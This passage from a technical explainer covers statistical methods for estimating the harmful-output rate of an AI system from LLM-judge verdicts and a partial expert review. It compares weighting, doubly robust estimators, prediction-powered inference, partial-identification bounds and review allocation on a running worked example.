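The estimate is again 5.12%, and worse predictions give the same result. Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance of harm for flagged outputs, 10% for those near the threshold and 1% for the rest. The predictions add up to 440 harmful outputs, the corrections are +240, −88 and −80, and the total is 512.

The predictions cancel exactly here because they are constant within each group and the script fixed the number of reviews per group. They change the estimate when either condition fails. In the earlier example, the script gave each unflagged output a 1 in 46 chance of review. It happened to pick 230 outputs instead of 200, and 5 of them were harmful. Plain weighting gave an estimate of 46 × 5, or 230, misses. Predicting 2% for every unflagged output gives 184 + 46 × (5 − 4.6), or about 202, because the formula accounts for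 the 30 extra reviews.

Predictions that vary within a group also correct for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that 300 of the 1,200 near-threshold outputs concern drugs. A random sample of 150 should include about 38 of them, but the script drew 50, and all four harmful outputs in the sample were among those. If the model predicts 8% for drug-related outputs (4 out of 50) and 0% for the others, the estimated number of harmful outputs in the group falls from 32 to 24.

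*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to LLM judges. The method does not assume that the judges are unbiased, calibrated or independent of one another, so a judge's score need not be a real probability. For example, a score of 0.9 might correspond to a 60% chance of harm. The developer can estimate the relationship between scores and harm from the reviewed outputs.

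The way we model the relationship between the judge's score and true quality affects precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* simulated a judge that gives scores from 1 to 3, with true quality rising unevenly with the score. All the corrected methods gave valid intervals, but the intervals were narrowest when the model used a flexible curve or a separate average for each score, and wider when it used a straight line.

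Better modelling can only go so far. For a fixed review rule, Gao and colleagues give the smallest variance achievable with plenty of data as

[ Var(*m*) + average of *m*(1 − *m*)/π ] / *N*

where *m* is now the true chance of harm given the records. The second term measures how unpredictable the expert labels remain, with more weight on outputs that had little chance of review. Flagged outputs add 0.038 to it and near-threshold outputs 0.025. If just one low-scoring output in 1,000 were harmful, that group would add 0.128, twice as much as the other two combined. The developer could reduce this only with records that better predict harm or with more reviews.

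### Double robustness

James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao developed this kind of estimator in a 1994 paper on regression with missing data. It is best known for double robustness, which means that, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the review probabilities are correct.

To illustrate this with the running example, suppose the developer forgets that the score influenced review and uses a review probability of 1 in 46 for all unflagged outputs. The table gives the estimated harmful rate with right and wrong review probabilities and predictions. Here, the right predictions are the harmful shares found in the three groups.

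| Predictions | Correct review probabilities | 1 in 46 for all unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 2.7% and 0% | 5.12% | 5.12% |
| 30%, 10% and 1% | 5.12% | 1.51% |

If the predictions are good, the residuals in each group add up to zero, so their weights do not matter. Correctly weighted residuals make up for bad predictions. When both the predictions and the weights are wrong, the estimate falls to less than a third of the correct value.

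The bias comes from multiplying the two errors. On average, the estimate is off by the mean, over all outputs, of

(true π / assumed π − 1) × (true chance of harm − predicted chance)

If either factor is zero for every output, the bias disappears. Because the two factors are multiplied, errors of about 10% in each would leave a bias of only about 1%. But in the bottom right cell of the table, the true review probability for near-threshold outputs is 5.75 times the assumed one, and the prediction is nearly four times too high.

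When a script chose the outputs for review at random, the developer knows the review probabilities and need not worry about wrong predictions. Without such a script, the developer has to estimate the probabilities, for example by modelling which outputs ended up with a label. Double robustness then offers less protection than its name suggests, since the estimated probabilities and the predictions may both be wrong.

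To compute standard confidence intervals with estimated probabilities, researchers typically have to assume that both models approach the truth fast enough, as Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) explain in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. A common requirement is that the models' errors shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. Having one correct model may therefore be enough for a good estimate but not for a trustworthy standard interval.

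When the review sample is small, the estimate can also depend on which estimator the developer uses. In *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling*, Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2025) study treatment effects in health records where investigators chose charts for validation partly by their error-prone entries. They derive two doubly robust estimators that are equivalent in large samples, but find that the results can differ meaningfully when the validated sample is small. A developer with few expert reviews could compute more than one such estimate and treat a large gap as a warning that they may be unreliable.

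Neither model can correct for hidden selection, because both use only the records.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers mostly know a simpler version of this estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method, PPI for short, that takes the average prediction over a large unlabelled dataset and subtracts the average prediction error in a small labelled one. For the harmful rate, that is

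*h* = flagged rate − (flagged share of reviewed outputs − harmful share of reviewed outputs)

The term in brackets, called the rectifier, estimates how far the flagged rate is from the true rate. One test of PPI used a computer-vision model and human classifications of some of the images to estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms. PPI needed 189 human labels to show that the share was above 20%, while an analysis of the labels alone needed 449.

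PPI for a simple average was not new, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge; survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. Song and colleagues derive PPI as the special case of the augmented estimator in which every output has the same review probability. Basic PPI therefore does not correct the bias that can arise when an output's chance of review depended on the records.

The developer's 600 reviews show how badly this can go. The judge flagged 400 of them (66.7%) and the experts found 244 harmful (40.7%), so PPI gives

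*h* = 8.0% − (66.7% − 40.7%) = −18.0%

PPI assumes that the 40-to-1 ratio of false alarms to misses among the reviewed outputs also holds in the log. If only the judge's verdict influenced which outputs were reviewed, weighting each false alarm by 2 and each miss by 46 reduces the correction from 26 percentage points to 1.36, and the estimate becomes 6.64%. With the score-based weights, the estimate is 5.12%.

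As with the Rogan–Gladen formula, the wrong estimate would look more plausible if the review were less skewed toward flagged outputs. If experts had read flagged outputs at only twice the rate of unflagged ones, unweighted PPI would give 3.8%, while weighted PPI gives 6.64%.

Developers can choose methods that allow for unequal review. Chen and colleagues compare nine prediction-based methods and find that six, including PPI and its best-known refinement, assume labels are missing completely at random. The other three, including their own, allow for recorded selection. Chen and colleagues also warn that the theory assumes a fixed prediction rule, which is less plausible if the provider keeps updating the model. For a judge, this means using one version for the whole log.

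### How much weight to give the judge

PPI can be less precise than a plain average of the expert labels, which ignores the judge. Song and colleagues explain that when few outputs have labels, PPI is more precise only if the variance of the judge's verdicts is less than twice their covariance with the truth. A judge that raises many false alarms can fail to meet this condition, because its verdicts vary a lot for reasons unrelated to harm.

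The refinement, PPI++, scales the judge's contribution by a number λ:

*h* = harmful share of reviewed + λ × (flagged share of log − flagged share of reviewed)

The estimate is the same as PPI when λ is 1 and uses only the experts' count when λ is 0. For a yes-or-no judge and randomly reviewed outputs, the best λ is the judge's precision minus its missed-harm rate. For the judge with a sensitivity of 72.3% and a specificity of 96.6%, that is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. Survey statisticians call this form a regression estimator.

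The following table compares the options for that judge, using the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. It assumes experts review 600 outputs drawn at random from 10,000, and gives standard errors in percentage points.

| Method | Harmful rate of 6.64% | Harmful rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' count alone | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.31 | 1.14 |
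| PPI | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| PPI++ | 0.80 | 0.38 |

At a harmful rate of 6.64%, PPI++ makes an estimate from 600 expert labels about as precise as 960 labels would give on their own. At 1%, the equivalent is only about 675 labels, and basic PPI has nearly twice the standard error of the experts' count alone. The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but when harm is rare, most of its flags are false alarms, and the best λ falls from 0.58 to 0.17.

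λ can also differ between groups. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses a separate value for each pair of models that people compare. A small value limits the damage where the judge is inaccurate, and the choice can also reduce the extra variance where human reviews are scarce and each one carries a large weight. In the paper's simulations, the average λ approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. A developer could likewise choose separate values for different topics or languages, given enough labels in each.

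Tuning λ cannot replace weighting, although it can appear to. Applied to the developer's 600 reviews with λ = 0.58, PPI++ gives 6.64%, because for a yes-or-no judge it reduces to the stratified estimate. But a program might calculate λ by dividing the covariance among reviewed outputs by the variance of the verdicts in the whole log. The reviewed outputs and the whole log are very different mixes here, so λ would be 1.75 and the estimated harmful rate would be −62%. Even with λ calculated correctly, this method does not use the judge's score, so it cannot produce the 5.12% estimate.

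### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed a version of the augmented estimator for social scientists who use language models to label documents. They call it design-based supervised learning, because its guarantees come from the way researchers choose documents for expert labelling. Researchers must know each document's probability of being chosen, which must be above zero.

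The method replaces each missing or observed label with a "pseudo-outcome":

prediction + (label − prediction)/π for a reviewed document, and the prediction alone for an unreviewed one.

The average of these pseudo-outcomes is the augmented estimate, but individual values can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the model predicts a 1% chance of harm for a low-scoring output with a review probability of 1 in 160. Its pseudo-outcome is 0.01 − 1.6, or −1.59, if an expert finds it harmless, and 158.41 if the expert finds it harmful. Neither value is a sensible estimate of harm for that output, so the developer should not use pseudo-outcomes to decide which outputs to block. They are useful in averages and regressions, for example to estimate whether harm is more common in medical conversations than in legal ones.

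Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 text-classification datasets, using the language model flan-ul2 for the automated labels and 100 expert labels per dataset. The table shows three of the results for estimating how common each category is. For datasets with several categories, the figures are averages across those categories. The typical error is the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

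| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Bias of raw model labels | Typical error, expert labels alone | Typical error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 points | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.8 points | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 9.8 points | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The combined method's 95% intervals contained the true share in 94% to 96% of simulations on these datasets. Intervals based on the raw model labels contained it in 0.6% of simulations for misinformation and 0% for toxicity. The correction removed large biases, but the model's labels added little information to the 100 expert labels for toxicity and hate speech. For misinformation, they helped about as much as 35 extra expert labels would have.

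Flan-ul2 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better on these tasks. A better model would make the intervals narrower, but the guarantee holds with either one. The guarantee does require the documents of interest to be available when the sample is drawn.

### Six estimators on the same data

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares the main options under random review: the raw judged rate, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, PPI, PPI++, an "efficient influence function" estimator and maximum likelihood. For a yes-or-no judge, the efficient influence function estimator is the stratified estimate. Maximum likelihood finds the harmful rate, sensitivity and specificity that together best explain all the data.

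With plenty of data, maximum likelihood and optimally tuned PPI++ are as precise as the stratified estimate. PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise. Rogan–Gladen does worse than maximum likelihood, even though both use the same sensitivity and specificity model, because it uses the labelled outputs only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of those outputs that were harmful, which is direct evidence about the rate when the sample is random.

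The simulations used 2,000 outputs, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with sensitivity and specificity of 60%, 70% or 80%. Experts labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the outputs, and each combination had 1,000 runs. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

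We can learn little about rare harms from this grid, since its lowest rate was 10% and its best specificity was 80%. A judge with that specificity flags a fifth of harmless outputs, which would make it a poor harm detector. The formulas also apply to rarer harms, as in the table of standard errors above, but they describe large samples. With 20 labels and a rate of 1%, most samples would contain no harmful outputs.

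The earlier Chatbot Arena test used two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and only about 40 to 50 labels in each of 1,000 random splits. The table adds the results for PPI and shows how often the intervals contained the true value. The width column gives the range of average widths across judges and pairs of models.

| Method | Width of 90% intervals | How often they contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
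| PPI++, efficient estimator, maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points | Slightly more than 90% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |

Intervals from the raw judged rate were unpredictable. On one pair, they almost always contained the true win rate for GPT-5.2, because the judge's errors happened to cancel, but never did for GPT-4o-mini.

### When Rogan–Gladen is still the better choice

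The ordering holds for labels drawn at random from the log, but it can reverse for labels collected another way. With the engineer's 100 known harmful and 100 known harmless outputs, Rogan–Gladen gave 7.2%. The judge flagged 37.5% of this test set, while 50% was harmful, so PPI would add the 12.5-point difference to the log's flagged share and give 20.5%. Averaging the test set's harmful share for each verdict over the log would give 28.3%. PPI and averaging both treat the engineer's even split as evidence about the log. Weighting cannot correct this because the probability of review depended on the true label, which nobody knows for the rest of the outputs.

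Rogan–Gladen can also share labels between models if the judge's error rates are the same for each, whereas PPI++, as Fiedler notes, generally needs labels for the particular model under evaluation. Fiedler's simulations of two models that differed in accuracy by 5 points suggest that this advantage is fragile. When the judge's Youden's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, sharing labels made the estimated difference in accuracy more biased than the difference in raw scores, while PPI++ intervals stayed close to their intended coverage.

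If the labels for checking the judge's error rates come from a random sample of each model's log, PPI++ can use them directly and more efficiently than Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen is most useful when the only labels available are for known examples that resemble the log. The plain-language summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget.

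### Tuning the judge on the labels that correct it

Using the same 600 expert labels first to improve the judge and then to correct its verdicts can make the correction too small. Developers will be tempted to do this because expert labels are expensive. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the prediction rule is independent of the labelled data, and *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that researchers trained the rule on separate data.

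In the simpler design, experts read 200 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and found 4 misses. Suppose an engineer then adds a line to the judge's prompt for each of the 4. The new judge catches all 4 but none of the other 180 or so misses in the log, and its other verdicts stay the same, so it now flags 804 outputs. The reviewed set no longer contains any misses, so the only correction is to subtract the 320 estimated false alarms. The estimated harmful rate falls from 6.64% to 4.84%, or 484 out of 10,000. The estimate now leaves out the roughly 180 unread harmful outputs because the judge was adjusted to fit the same sample used to count its misses.

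In the extreme case, the judge's prompt would include all 600 reviewed outputs and their labels as examples. The judge could then match the experts perfectly on those outputs, and the correction would be zero however badly it did on the other 9,400. Using the labels to choose a prompt carries a similar risk. If a team tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the experts, that agreement will usually be partly due to luck. The same applies to choosing a flagging threshold or a judge model this way.

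Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. In their housing data, using the same records to train the price model and correct it produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often. Adding more unlabelled records would not have helped, because the problem comes from the errors measured on the labelled records.

The simplest remedy is to divide the labels at random, tune the judge on one part and correct it with the other. The review probabilities then have to change too. If the developer sets aside half the labels in each group for tuning, each remaining flagged output counts as 4 instead of 2, and each unflagged one as 92 instead of 46. This leaves about two of the four misses for the correction, which is a lot to give up for a slightly better judge.

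Cross-fitting avoids most of that loss by giving every label both jobs, but never for the same output:

1. Divide the whole log at random into, say, five parts.
2. For each part, tune a version of the judge using only the expert labels from the other four.
3. Use that version to judge the outputs in the part it has not seen, including the unreviewed ones.
4. Combine the predictions and weighted residuals from all five parts in the augmented formula.

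Each output needs only one new verdict, so judging takes about as much computation as before. The original verdicts and scores still determine the review probabilities, because the script used them to choose outputs for review.

Cross-fitting works best when a program does the tuning. In their experiments, Egami and colleagues split the data into five parts and trained a statistical model on the expert labels and the language model's output. Song and colleagues warn against using the whole dataset for any preparation or choice of settings, because this leaks information between the parts. A person who has read all 600 labels cannot forget them when writing the prompt for the next part. Egami and colleagues leave the effect of adjusting prompts after a preliminary check to future work. Until that is studied, a developer who tunes prompts by hand should not show the prompt writer the labels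 used for the correction.

Choosing λ in PPI++ also reuses the labels, but it adjusts only one number, and the reuse has little effect in large samples. The same is true of estimating the harmful share in a few large groups. The danger from reusing labels grows as the developer adjusts more things and shrinks as the number of labels increases. This log has 4 relevant labels for missed harms.

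## When reviewers chose outputs for reasons nobody recorded

Weighting requires a record of why experts reviewed some outputs and not others. It fails under hidden selection, for example when nobody logged that a user had complained about an answer, a support agent had escalated a conversation, or a reviewer had skipped outputs that looked tedious.

Suppose the 200 unflagged outputs in the running example reached the experts in this way, while a script still drew the 400 flagged ones at random.

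### Why weighting fails

Inverse-probability weighting counts each of the 200 reviewed outputs as 46 outputs. The 4 harmful and 196 harmless ones get the same weight because the judge gave them the same verdict, so the estimated missed-harm rate is 2% whatever the weight is. If the 9,200 unflagged outputs contained 531 harmful ones, the right weights would be about 133 for each harmful output and 44 for each harmless one. Calculating those weights requires knowing the number of harmful outputs, which is what the developer wants to estimate.

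Adding topic, length or score to the weights helps only as far as those features explain the reviewers' choices. Harmful and harmless outputs that match on every recorded feature still get equal weights. A model that predicts harm doesn't solve the problem either, because it learns from the same reviewed outputs. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) explains that when selection depends on the outcome itself, observed cases can differ arbitrarily from the rest, so inference is essentially impossible without further assumptions.

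The developer can still extrapolate from part of the queue if it knows how each output got there. Suppose 50 of the 200 came from complaints, and a script drew the other 150 at random from the unflagged outputs nobody had complained about. Experts found 3 harmful outputs among the complaints and 1 in the script's sample. The 3 are added to the total but not used to estimate how many other outputs are harmful. The script's sample represents the other 9,150 unflagged outputs, so an estimated 1 in 150 of those, or 61, are harmful. Adding the 480 harmful outputs among the flagged ones gives a total of 544, or 5.4%. This estimate is very imprecise because the 61 is based on a single harmful output, but the complaints no longer distort it.

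### Worst-case bounds

If the developer knows nothing about how reviewers chose outputs, it can still calculate the lowest and highest harmful rates consistent with the labels. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general formula. The rate is lowest if every unread output is harmless and highest if every one is harmful. Experts found 244 harmful outputs and never read 9,400, so the rate is between 244/10,000 and 9,644/10,000, or 2.4% and 96.4%.

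This range needs no confidence interval, because it covers every way of filling in the missing labels for this log. Its width equals the unreviewed share of the log, so another 600 reviews would only narrow it from 94 percentage points to 88. The developer needs assumptions to get a much narrower range from so few reviews.

| Assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| Unread outputs are no more harmful overall than reviewed ones | 2.4% | 40.7% |
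| The same, within the flagged and unflagged groups separately | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Reviewed flagged outputs are representative | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Reviewed flagged outputs are representative, and unread unflagged outputs are no more harmful than reviewed ones | 4.8% | 6.6% |

In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) made the same assumption about people untested for coronavirus as the one made here about unread outputs. Early in the pandemic, tests mostly went to people with symptoms or known contacts, so untested people were presumably less likely to be infected. In Illinois, where about 0.5% of people had been tested by April 6, 2020, the assumption roughly halved the range of possible infection rates, but the range still ran from 0.1% to 51.7%.

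For AI outputs, the assumption is reasonable if complaints drove the reviews. If reviewers avoided long or upsetting conversations, the unread outputs are probably more harmful than the reviewed ones, and 6.6% becomes the lower limit instead of the upper one. If both complaints and avoidance affected which outputs were reviewed, the developer can't assume that 6.6% is either limit. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

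A better record of why labels are missing can narrow the range with much weaker assumptions. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) applies this approach to a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi. Suppose the script drew 230 unflagged outputs at random, and reviewers read 200 and skipped 30. The script left out the other 8,970 purely by chance, so only the 30 skipped outputs are in doubt. Depending on how many of those are harmful, the 230 contain between 4 and 34 harmful outputs. The harmful rate for the whole log is therefore between 6.4% and 18.4%, before allowing for sampling error.

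The same exercise gives bounds on a judge's accuracy. Kosinski and Barnhart (2003), in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test*, plot every pair of sensitivity and specificity values that some assignment of the missing labels could produce, and call the result the test ignorance region. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, applies the method to 487 emergency patients who had a heart scan, of whom 78 also had the definitive examination. The scan's sensitivity is 74% among those 78 and 24% after the Begg–Greenes correction. Without assumptions about the other 409 patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

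Alonzo also found that the uncorrected sensitivity and specificity, as a pair, fell outside the region. The same is true of the developer's uncorrected figures, which earlier gave an impossible rate of harmful outputs, minus 69%.

### The selection ratio

Between assuming nothing and assuming that reviewers chose at random, the developer can ask how strongly harm influenced their choices. Let *L* be the review probability of harmful unflagged outputs divided by that of harmless unflagged outputs. If *L* is 3, a harmful output was three times as likely to reach an expert. Selection then multiplies the odds of harm by *L*, so

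true odds = observed odds / *L*

The experts found 4 harmful and 196 harmless outputs, so the observed odds of harm are 0.0204. If *L* is 3, the true odds are a third of that, or 0.0068, which means about 0.68% of unflagged outputs are harmful, or 62 of the 9,200. Adding the 480 harmful outputs among those flagged gives 542, or 5.4% of all outputs.

| *L* | Harmful unflagged outputs | Harmful rate | Judge's sensitivity |
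|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 5.0% | 96% |
| 3 | 62 | 5.4% | 89% |
| 1 | 184 | 6.6% | 72% |
| 1/3 | 531 | 10.1% | 47% |
| 1/10 | 1,559 | 20.4% | 24% |

No matter how strongly reviewers favoured harmful outputs, the estimate can't fall below 4.8%, because the flagged outputs and the 4 known misses are enough to support that figure. But if reviewers avoided harmful outputs, the estimate has almost no upper limit. The developer should therefore worry more about the outputs reviewers skipped than about complaints.

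The labels constrain *L* very little. An *L* above 47 would imply fewer misses than the 4 the experts found, and an *L* below about 1/2,250 would imply more harmful outputs than there are outputs in the group. Any value between those limits fits the data perfectly.

In 1993, Zhou proposed a correction for medical tests based on this ratio, with separate values for positive and negative results. Alonzo notes that investigators rarely know either value. In the running example, the flagged group would need its own ratio if people had also chosen the flagged outputs by hand. A ratio of 3 in both groups would give a harmful rate of 3.3%, and a ratio of 1/3 in both would give 11.9%.

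Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, limits the ratio of the odds of being tested instead of the ratio of the probabilities. The two ratios are close when few cases are tested. Limiting the odds ratio to between 1/3 and 3 gives the developer a range of 5.4% to 10.0%, compared with 5.4% to 10.1% for *L*.

Stoye also explains why it is better to make assumptions about selection than about error rates among the cases that tested negative. Manski and Molinari had assumed that between 10% and 40% of people with negative tests were infected. Under that assumption, the upper limit on the infection rate could not fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. A developer who assumes a missed-harm rate of 1% to 5% similarly determines most of the estimate in advance, whereas with a range for *L*, the level depends on the experts' labels.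 Stoye's weakest version assumed only a range for the test's sensitivity and that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as uninfected people. That was enough to put Italy's infection fatality rate well above that of influenza by mid-April 2020.

*L* can vary between outputs. Rotnitzky, Faraggi and Schisterman (2006) let it depend on the recorded features in *Doubly robust estimation of the area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve*. As Alonzo describes their model, the log-odds that a case goes unverified are an unknown function of those features, plus *q* if the patient is ill. The analyst chooses *q* and estimates the function from the data. A *q* of zero means that selection depended only on the recorded features, and a *q* of 1.1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1/3. A developer could set *q* to zero for short conversations and 1.1 for long ones. Later researchers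 recommended repeating the estimate for several reasonable choices of *q*.

### Six estimators under selection by price

Song and colleagues' housing experiment, described earlier, shows how methods that assume *L* is 1 perform when it isn't. Houses priced above a cutoff, set at the 60th or 80th percentile, had a sampling weight of 2, 5 or 10, while the others had a weight of 1.

The six biased methods were PPI, PPI++, two cross-fitted versions of PPI, predict-then-debias and a plain regression on the labelled houses. Moving the cutoff had no clear effect on the bias, unlike raising the weight. Some estimates were close to the true value, which the researchers attributed to coincidence.

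If the aim had been to estimate the share of houses above the cutoff, the weight would have been exactly *L*. With the cutoff at the 80th percentile and a weight of 10, expensive houses would make up about 71% of a small labelled sample instead of 20%. Dividing the observed odds of 2.5 by 10 would give odds of 0.25, which correspond to the correct share of 20%. An analyst who knew the weight could make this correction, but none of the six methods includes it.

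### Defending a range for *L*

The developer needs reasons for its range, and the best ones come from how the queue worked. Suppose reviewers say that they skipped many long conversations, and timestamps suggest that they read long ones at a fifth of the rate of short ones. If nothing else about the outputs influenced their choices, *L* can't be below 1/5, even if every harmful output was in a long conversation. If half of the harmful outputs and a tenth of the harmless ones were in long conversations, then

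*L* = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.60 / 0.92 = 0.65

and the harmful rate is 7.6%.

The effect of ignoring a recorded feature gives a benchmark for *L*. In the earlier example, where a script favoured unflagged outputs with scores near the threshold, ignoring the score was equivalent to assuming that *L* was 1 when it was 5.8. Ignoring the judge's verdict in the full set of 600 reviews would be equivalent to assuming that *L* was 1 when it was 9.6. An unrecorded reason would probably be less closely related to harm than the verdict is, but a range of 1/3 to 3 is not extreme. To defend a much narrower range, such as 0.9 to 1.1, a developer would need strong evidence that reviewers had almost no discretion.

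The range of 5.4% to 10.1% should also allow for sampling error in the 4 misses out of 200. Applying each end of the range for *L* to the matching end of the Wilson interval gives 5.0% to 17.4%. This is cautious because it assumes that selection and sampling error are both at their limits in the same direction. Alonzo describes Bayesian methods that instead put a probability distribution on *L*. If the developer thinks *L* is most likely near 1 and has a 95% chance of being between 1/3 and 3, combining the two uncertainties on the log-odds scale gives about 5.2% to 12.4%. Both calculations leave out the small sampling error in the flagged group.

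Sometimes it is easier to work backwards from a decision. If the developer has promised to keep the harmful rate below 9%, the promise fails once the unflagged outputs contain more than 420 harmful ones, which corresponds to an *L* of 0.43. The people who ran the queue then have to judge whether harmless outputs could have been more than 2.3 times as likely as harmful ones to get a review.

### Estimating the selection from the data

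Selection models are designed to estimate the strength of hidden selection from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to specify it. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* cites James Heckman's 1979 model as the classical example of parametric assumptions about both the outcome and the missingness. The model has one equation for the outcome and another for whether anyone observes it, and each includes a random term for factors missing from the records. In the standard version, these two terms follow a joint normal distribution. A positive correlation between them would mean that outputs more likely to be reviewed than the records suggest also tend to be more harmful than the records suggest.

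The model estimates that correlation by comparing outputs with different recorded chances of review. If the experts found harm more often in outputs that were unlikely to be reviewed, after accounting for the features that predict harm, the model attributes this to reviewers picking out harmful cases. It then extrapolates to the unread outputs. This works best with a recorded variable that affects the chance of review but is unrelated to harm, such as how busy the reviewers were when an output arrived. Without one, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, which the developer cannot check on unread outputs.

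Kosinski and Barnhart published a medical model of this kind in 2003, alongside their test ignorance region. Alonzo explains that it uses separate regressions for disease, for the test result given disease, and for verification given both. The investigator can test for hidden selection by checking whether disease predicts verification in the last regression. Because the data alone cannot reveal hidden selection when only the expert label is missing, this test relies on the form assumed for the regressions. A wrong form could create or hide an apparent effect of disease on verification. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) repeats Liu and Zhou's warning that validating such models may not be feasible, because the disease labels needed to check them are missing.

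A variable like reviewer workload, which economists call an instrumental variable, can also narrow the worst-case bounds without any assumption about distributions. Suppose unflagged outputs fell at random into different shifts, and on one quiet shift reviewers read 90% of that shift's unflagged outputs. They found harmful outputs amounting to 2% of the shift's unflagged total. The unread 10% could all be harmless or all be harmful, so the missed-harm rate is between 2% and 12%. Because outputs fell into shifts at random, the same range applies to the whole unflagged group, apart from sampling error, and the harmful rate for the log is between 6.6% and 15.8%. Each shift gives its own range, and Manski shows that the combined range contains only the values they all share. If they share none, outputs did not fall into shifts independently of harm. The method helps only if reviewers read most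 of the outputs on at least one shift. If they read 2% on every shift, each range would be about 98 percentage points wide.

### A random audit of the unread outputs

The surest remedy is to review a random sample of the outputs nobody has read. Manski and Molinari noted that researchers had recommended random testing to solve a similar missing-data problem during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Suppose a script draws 300 of the 9,000 unread unflagged outputs, and experts read them all and find 3 harmful.

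1. The audit puts the harmful share of the unread unflagged outputs at 3/300, or 1%, which is 90 outputs.
2. The 4 misses from the original 200 reviews bring the unflagged total to 94.
3. The flagged outputs contribute 480, if the precision of 60% is sound.
4. The total is 574 out of 10,000, or 5.7%.

How people chose the original 200 outputs no longer matters, because those outputs no longer represent any others. Pooling the two sets of reviews would treat the 200 as a random sample again, so the unrecorded reasons for choosing them would again affect the estimate. Using the pooled count of 7 harmful outputs in 500 would give 6.1%.

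Combining Wilson intervals for the audit and the flagged reviews gives a range of about 5.0% to 7.5% for the harmful rate. This range assumes that the flagged outputs were chosen for review at random. If people had also chosen those by hand, the 400 unread flagged outputs could contain from 0 to 400 harmful ones, and the harmful rate could be from 3.3% to 7.3% before allowing for sampling error in the audit. Reviewing a random sample of those 400 would remove most of that uncertainty.

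The experts have to label every output in the audit, including the long and unpleasant ones. If they skipped 30 of the 300 and still found 3 harmful outputs among the other 270, the estimate could be anywhere from 5.7%, if all the skipped outputs were harmless, to 14.7%, if all were harmful. Replacing the skipped outputs with 30 easier ones would hide this uncertainty without reducing it.

The audit also provides an estimate of *L*. If 94 of the 9,200 unflagged outputs are harmful, the original queue picked up 4 of the 94 (4.3%) and 196 of the 9,106 harmless ones (2.2%), so *L* was about 2. Given the audit's margin of error, *L* for this log could be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.4. The developer could use the estimate to correct another month's reviews if the queue worked in the same way, but the plausible range would widen to about 0.4 to 9, because the number of misses in the original 200 was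 partly due to chance.

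## Choosing which outputs to review next

Reviewing 400 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs gave the developer a standard error of 0.93 percentage points, compared with 1.02 for a simple random sample. When a script draws the outputs, the developer can choose how many to take from each group, which can make the estimate much more precise for the same amount of expert time. The standard errors in this section leave out finite-population corrections.

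### Neyman allocation

The variance of the stratified estimate has one term for each group:

Var(*h*) = (*W*₁*S*₁)²/*n*₁ + (*W*₀*S*₀)²/*n*₀

Here *W* is a group's share of the log, *n* is the number of reviews it gets, and *S* is the standard deviation of its expert labels, which equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when a share *p* of the group is harmful. The subscript 1 means flagged outputs and 0 means unflagged ones.

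One more review in a group lowers its term by about (*WS*/*n*)². If that reduction is larger in one group than in the other, moving a review there improves the estimate. At the best split the two reductions are equal, so

*n*₁/*n*₀ = *W*₁*S*₁ / *W*₀*S*₀

This is Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman. Each group gets reviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. In the running example:

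- Flagged outputs have *S* = √(0.60 × 0.40) = 0.490, and 0.08 × 0.490 = 0.039.
- Unflagged outputs have *S* = √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.140, and 0.92 × 0.140 = 0.129.

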